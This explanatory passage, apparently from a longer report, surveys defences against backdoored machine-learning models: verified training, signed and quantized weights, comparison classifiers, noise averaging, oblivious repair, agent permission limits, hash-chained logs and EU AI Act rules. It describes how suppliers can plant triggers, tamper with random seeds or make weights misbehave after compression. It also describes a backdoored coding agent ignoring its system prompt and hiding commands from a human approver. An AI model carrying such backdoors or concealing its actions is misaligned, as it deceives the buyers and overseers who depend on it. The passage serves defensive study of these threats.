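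*Verde* (2025) uses a similar procedure to settle disputes between companies that have each run the same training job, with a referee recalculating a single operation. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a 1.6-billion-parameter language model from the company Gensyn, along with its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and get the same result, bit for bit. No single volunteer could replay the whole run, so the plan is for many people to check different steps.

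That plan needs nearly complete coverage. If a trainer tampers with *k* steps and auditors check a random share *q* of them all, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With five altered steps and 1 per cent of steps checked, this is about 5 per cent.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the work by combining quick tests of the model's behaviour during training with occasional replays. Their method can also show whether particular data went into the run, if someone knows which data to check for.

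A cryptographic proof would let an auditor verify the training process without rerunning any of it or seeing the data. But in *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe proofs of the full process as requiring too much computation to be practical for language models. The table gives the reported resource requirements.

| Method | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step (Kaizen, as cited by Liang and colleagues) | About 15 minutes per training step | A small image network |
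| Srivastava, Arora and Boneh | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor | Models of up to 117 million parameters |
| *Verde* | Between 2 and 10 times the usual total | Models including a 1-billion-parameter Llama |
| Liu and Sharma | "Minimal overhead" for the trainer | Language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters |

At 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, even for the small image network.

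Liang and colleagues' own proof takes much less computation because it leaves out the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves how well those weights score. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. This stops a developer from swapping in a better model for the test, but a backdoored model would pass without a swap because the auditor's questions are unlikely to contain the trigger.

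### Why the proof must cover the random numbers

For some training methods, a malicious training provider could plant an undetectable backdoor just by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so a proof that the model was trained correctly has to cover those numbers too.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The bank can supply the random numbers itself. Snoogle can prove that it drew them properly. Or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

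OPEN-1B calculates each random number from a published starting value (the *seed*) and the number's position in the sequence, so anyone can check the numbers. But the developer still picked the seed, and a dishonest developer could try many seeds and keep the one it liked best. This leaves the developer much less freedom than choosing every number separately, and if someone else chose the seed, the developer would lose even that freedom.

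A bigger limitation of verified training, which Goldwasser and colleagues also point out, is that it suits a customer who knows exactly how to train the model and only lacks the computers. Most customers are paying for expertise as well, so they have no agreed procedure to check against. Verification also doesn't protect against poison in the agreed data. It covers only training, so Snoogle could still put a filter in front of a verified model.

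### After training: signed weights

A publisher can sign a model much as software companies sign their programs. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a widely used system. The software calculates a hash of the files and signs the hash, and a public log helps users verify the signature. A buyer who checks the signature can tell whether anyone has altered the files, in storage or in transit, since the publisher released them. The check can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher inserted, because the publisher signs the backdoor along with the rest of the model.

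Publishers often sign only some of a model's files. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), this leaves the templates and settings around the weights open to change, but signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs closes the gap.

Many people also run a file that the original publisher never signed. To fit a model on a home computer, someone, usually a third party, *quantizes* it, storing each weight with fewer digits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get an identical file.

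Poor record-keeping is the main obstacle to checking that whoever compressed a model added nothing to it. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. If publishers recorded those details, buyers could do this check themselves. The check would not help if the original weights were malicious. An attacker can also design weights that misbehave only after compression, so tests of the original model would miss the problem.

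### Comparing answers with a second model

Like several of the trigger searches, a buyer can compare a suspect model with a trusted relative, and comparing only their answers requires no access to the weights. The bank could run every application through a second classifier from an unrelated supplier and send any disagreement to a member of staff. Snoogle's key was made for Snoogle's classifier, so changing a request from $20,000 to $20,013 should not affect the other one. The bank would catch the doctored application without knowing that a trigger existed.

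Classifiers without backdoors also disagree. If they differ on 3 per cent of 10,000 applications, staff have 300 to read. Comparing answers is harder with chatbots, because two good replies to the same question rarely match word for word. Two language models may also have learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned web pages. And whoever runs the comparison software could ignore a disagreement or invent one.

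### Adding noise to the input

Snoogle's trigger is a tiny, precise change, so the bank could try to blur it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that replaces the classifier's answer with an average over nearby inputs:

*g*(*x*) = average of *h*(*x* + *r*) over random noise *r*,

where *h* is the suspect classifier.

Suppose the bank varies only the loan amount, by up to $500 either way. For a request of $20,000, it averages over amounts from $19,500 to $20,500. For $20,013, it averages over $19,513 to $20,513, which is almost the same range. If the trigger changes the amount by *n* dollars and the bank varies it by up to *σ* dollars either way, the two averages can differ by at most *n*/*σ*, on a scale where −1 means refuse and +1 means approve. Here that is 13/500, or 0.026, so the trigger can change the decision only in a very close case.

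The guarantee depends on knowing how large the trigger can be. If Snoogle knows the bank's noise level, it can design a backdoor that needs a change of $900. The limit is then 1.8, which allows almost any swing from refusal to approval. More noise would restore the protection, but the classifier could then no longer tell a modest loan from a large one. The defence also needs a way to measure the size of a change. A change to a loan amount can be measured in dollars, but adding the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is a change with no obvious size.

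A backdoor can also survive averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which the US tax authority buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company, which has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Small changes to the figures on a return don't change the name, so the detector gives the same wrong answer for every nearby input, and the average is wrong too.

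### Repairing answers without finding the fault

*Oblivious Defense* proposes querying the suspect model on entirely different inputs from the one you care about. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on faulty programs. Take a program that adds whole numbers, wrapping round after some maximum as a clock does, and gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To add *x* and *y*, pick a random number *u* and ask for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*. Then ask the program to add the two results:

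(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*.

Each of the three answers is wrong at most 15 per cent of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which questions the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers nearly follow a *linear* rule, such as a credit limit that rises by a fixed amount for each extra dollar of income. To get the answer for a suspicious input *x\**, the defender draws two random inputs, *x* and *x*′, that lie on a straight line with it. Each of them, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, so the model is probably accurate there. If they are at distances *t* and *t*′ from *x\**, the defender extends the line through the model's two answers back to *x\**:

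*y\** = (*t*′*f*(*x*) − *t* *f*(*x*′)) / (*t*′ − *t*).

For example, suppose the customer earns $40,000, and the model gives a limit of $10,000 for an income of $50,000 and $12,000 for an income of $60,000. A line through these two points gives a limit of $8,000 for this customer, whatever the model would have answered if asked directly. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter.

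This method needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But small errors grow when the defender extends the line. In the basic version, getting within *δ* of the right answer with *n* variables requires a model that is already within *δ*/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 variables and a tolerance of $1,000, the model must already be within 50 cents on most inputs.

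The method also covers *polynomial* rules, which can include squares and products of the variables, but errors grow much faster. For a rule with *n* variables and degree *d* (the highest power it contains), the factor is roughly (*nd*²)ᵈ, which is about 700 million for 100 variables and degree 3.

The third class consists of *Fourier-heavy* functions, which include shallow decision trees. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of *parity checks*, each of which reports whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is very small. A sufficiently accurate model of such a function must give noticeable weight to the same checks, whatever else the attacker did to it. The defender uses the model only to identify these checks, then estimates their weights from its own trusted examples. This produces a complete new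 model that is essentially independent of the attacker's choices. For some Fourier-heavy functions, this method takes less computing than the known ways of learning them from scratch.

All these guarantees require the defender to know how ordinary inputs are distributed and assume that the attacker doesn't control the correct answers. An attacker could therefore still poison the labels in the defender's own examples or compromise the software that carries out the repair.

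Language models are far from meeting these conditions. The repair needs a formula that connects the right answer for one input to the right answers for other, randomly chosen inputs, but nobody can calculate the capital of Peru from the capitals of Chile and Bolivia. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether suitable families of functions are common in real data. Their result matters mainly because it shows that it may be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it.

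### Limiting what an agent can do

For coding agents of the kind that Minnich and colleagues warn about, the most practical defence is to restrict what the agents can do. A backdoored agent can't send files to a stranger if it has no internet connection. It can delete only the files it has permission to change, and backups limit that damage. These restrictions work for any trigger, including one that no scanner could find.

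The harness, the program that carries out the agent's actions, has to enforce the limits on what the agent can do. An instruction in the system prompt is not enough, because a backdoor may make the agent ignore it. If a person approves risky actions, the harness should show them the exact command, since a backdoored agent can leave it out of its summary.

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent misuse of the ones it keeps. An agent whose job is to write code can write insecure code, and a chatbot with no tools can still give slanted advice. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, which tempts people to loosen them. Anyone who can change the permissions also has a way to override the limits.

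### Keeping logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Some organisations list the components in each piece of software, which for AI products can include the model. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list doesn't record where a change came from, including which AI model produced it and any human review. To investigate a strange reply, a buyer also needs to know who changed each prompt, filter, router setting or model version, and when.

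The supplier usually writes this record and might have a reason to edit it. One remedy is to chain the entries together, so that each hash depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*).

A customer who keeps a copy of the latest hash can tell if anyone has rewritten an earlier entry. The hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the supplier logged everything. Some cryptographic systems can prove that a committed model produced a particular output. Such a proof would expose a secret switch to another model, but not a backdoor in the committed model.

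### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, which the Act describes as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically.

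Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

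The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank's loan classifier would fall under Article 15 from December 2027. A chatbot that only answers questions about savings accounts probably would not. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" plainly covers an outsider who poisons the data, but it is a poor fit for a supplier that builds in a hidden rule itself.

The 2025 US AI Action Plan directs CAISI, a government agency, to test foreign models for backdoors. This instruction doesn't require companies to test or disclose anything, and it doesn't cover American models. A buyer can read the results CAISI publishes, but those results can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

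NIST's attack taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It gives buyers and suppliers shared definitions of poisoning and backdoor attacks and describes known defences and their limits, but it sets no standard that a model can pass or fail. In 2026, a bank can't rely on any of these three documents to secure data records, a signed release or notice of every version change, so if it wants these it should require them in its contract with the supplier.
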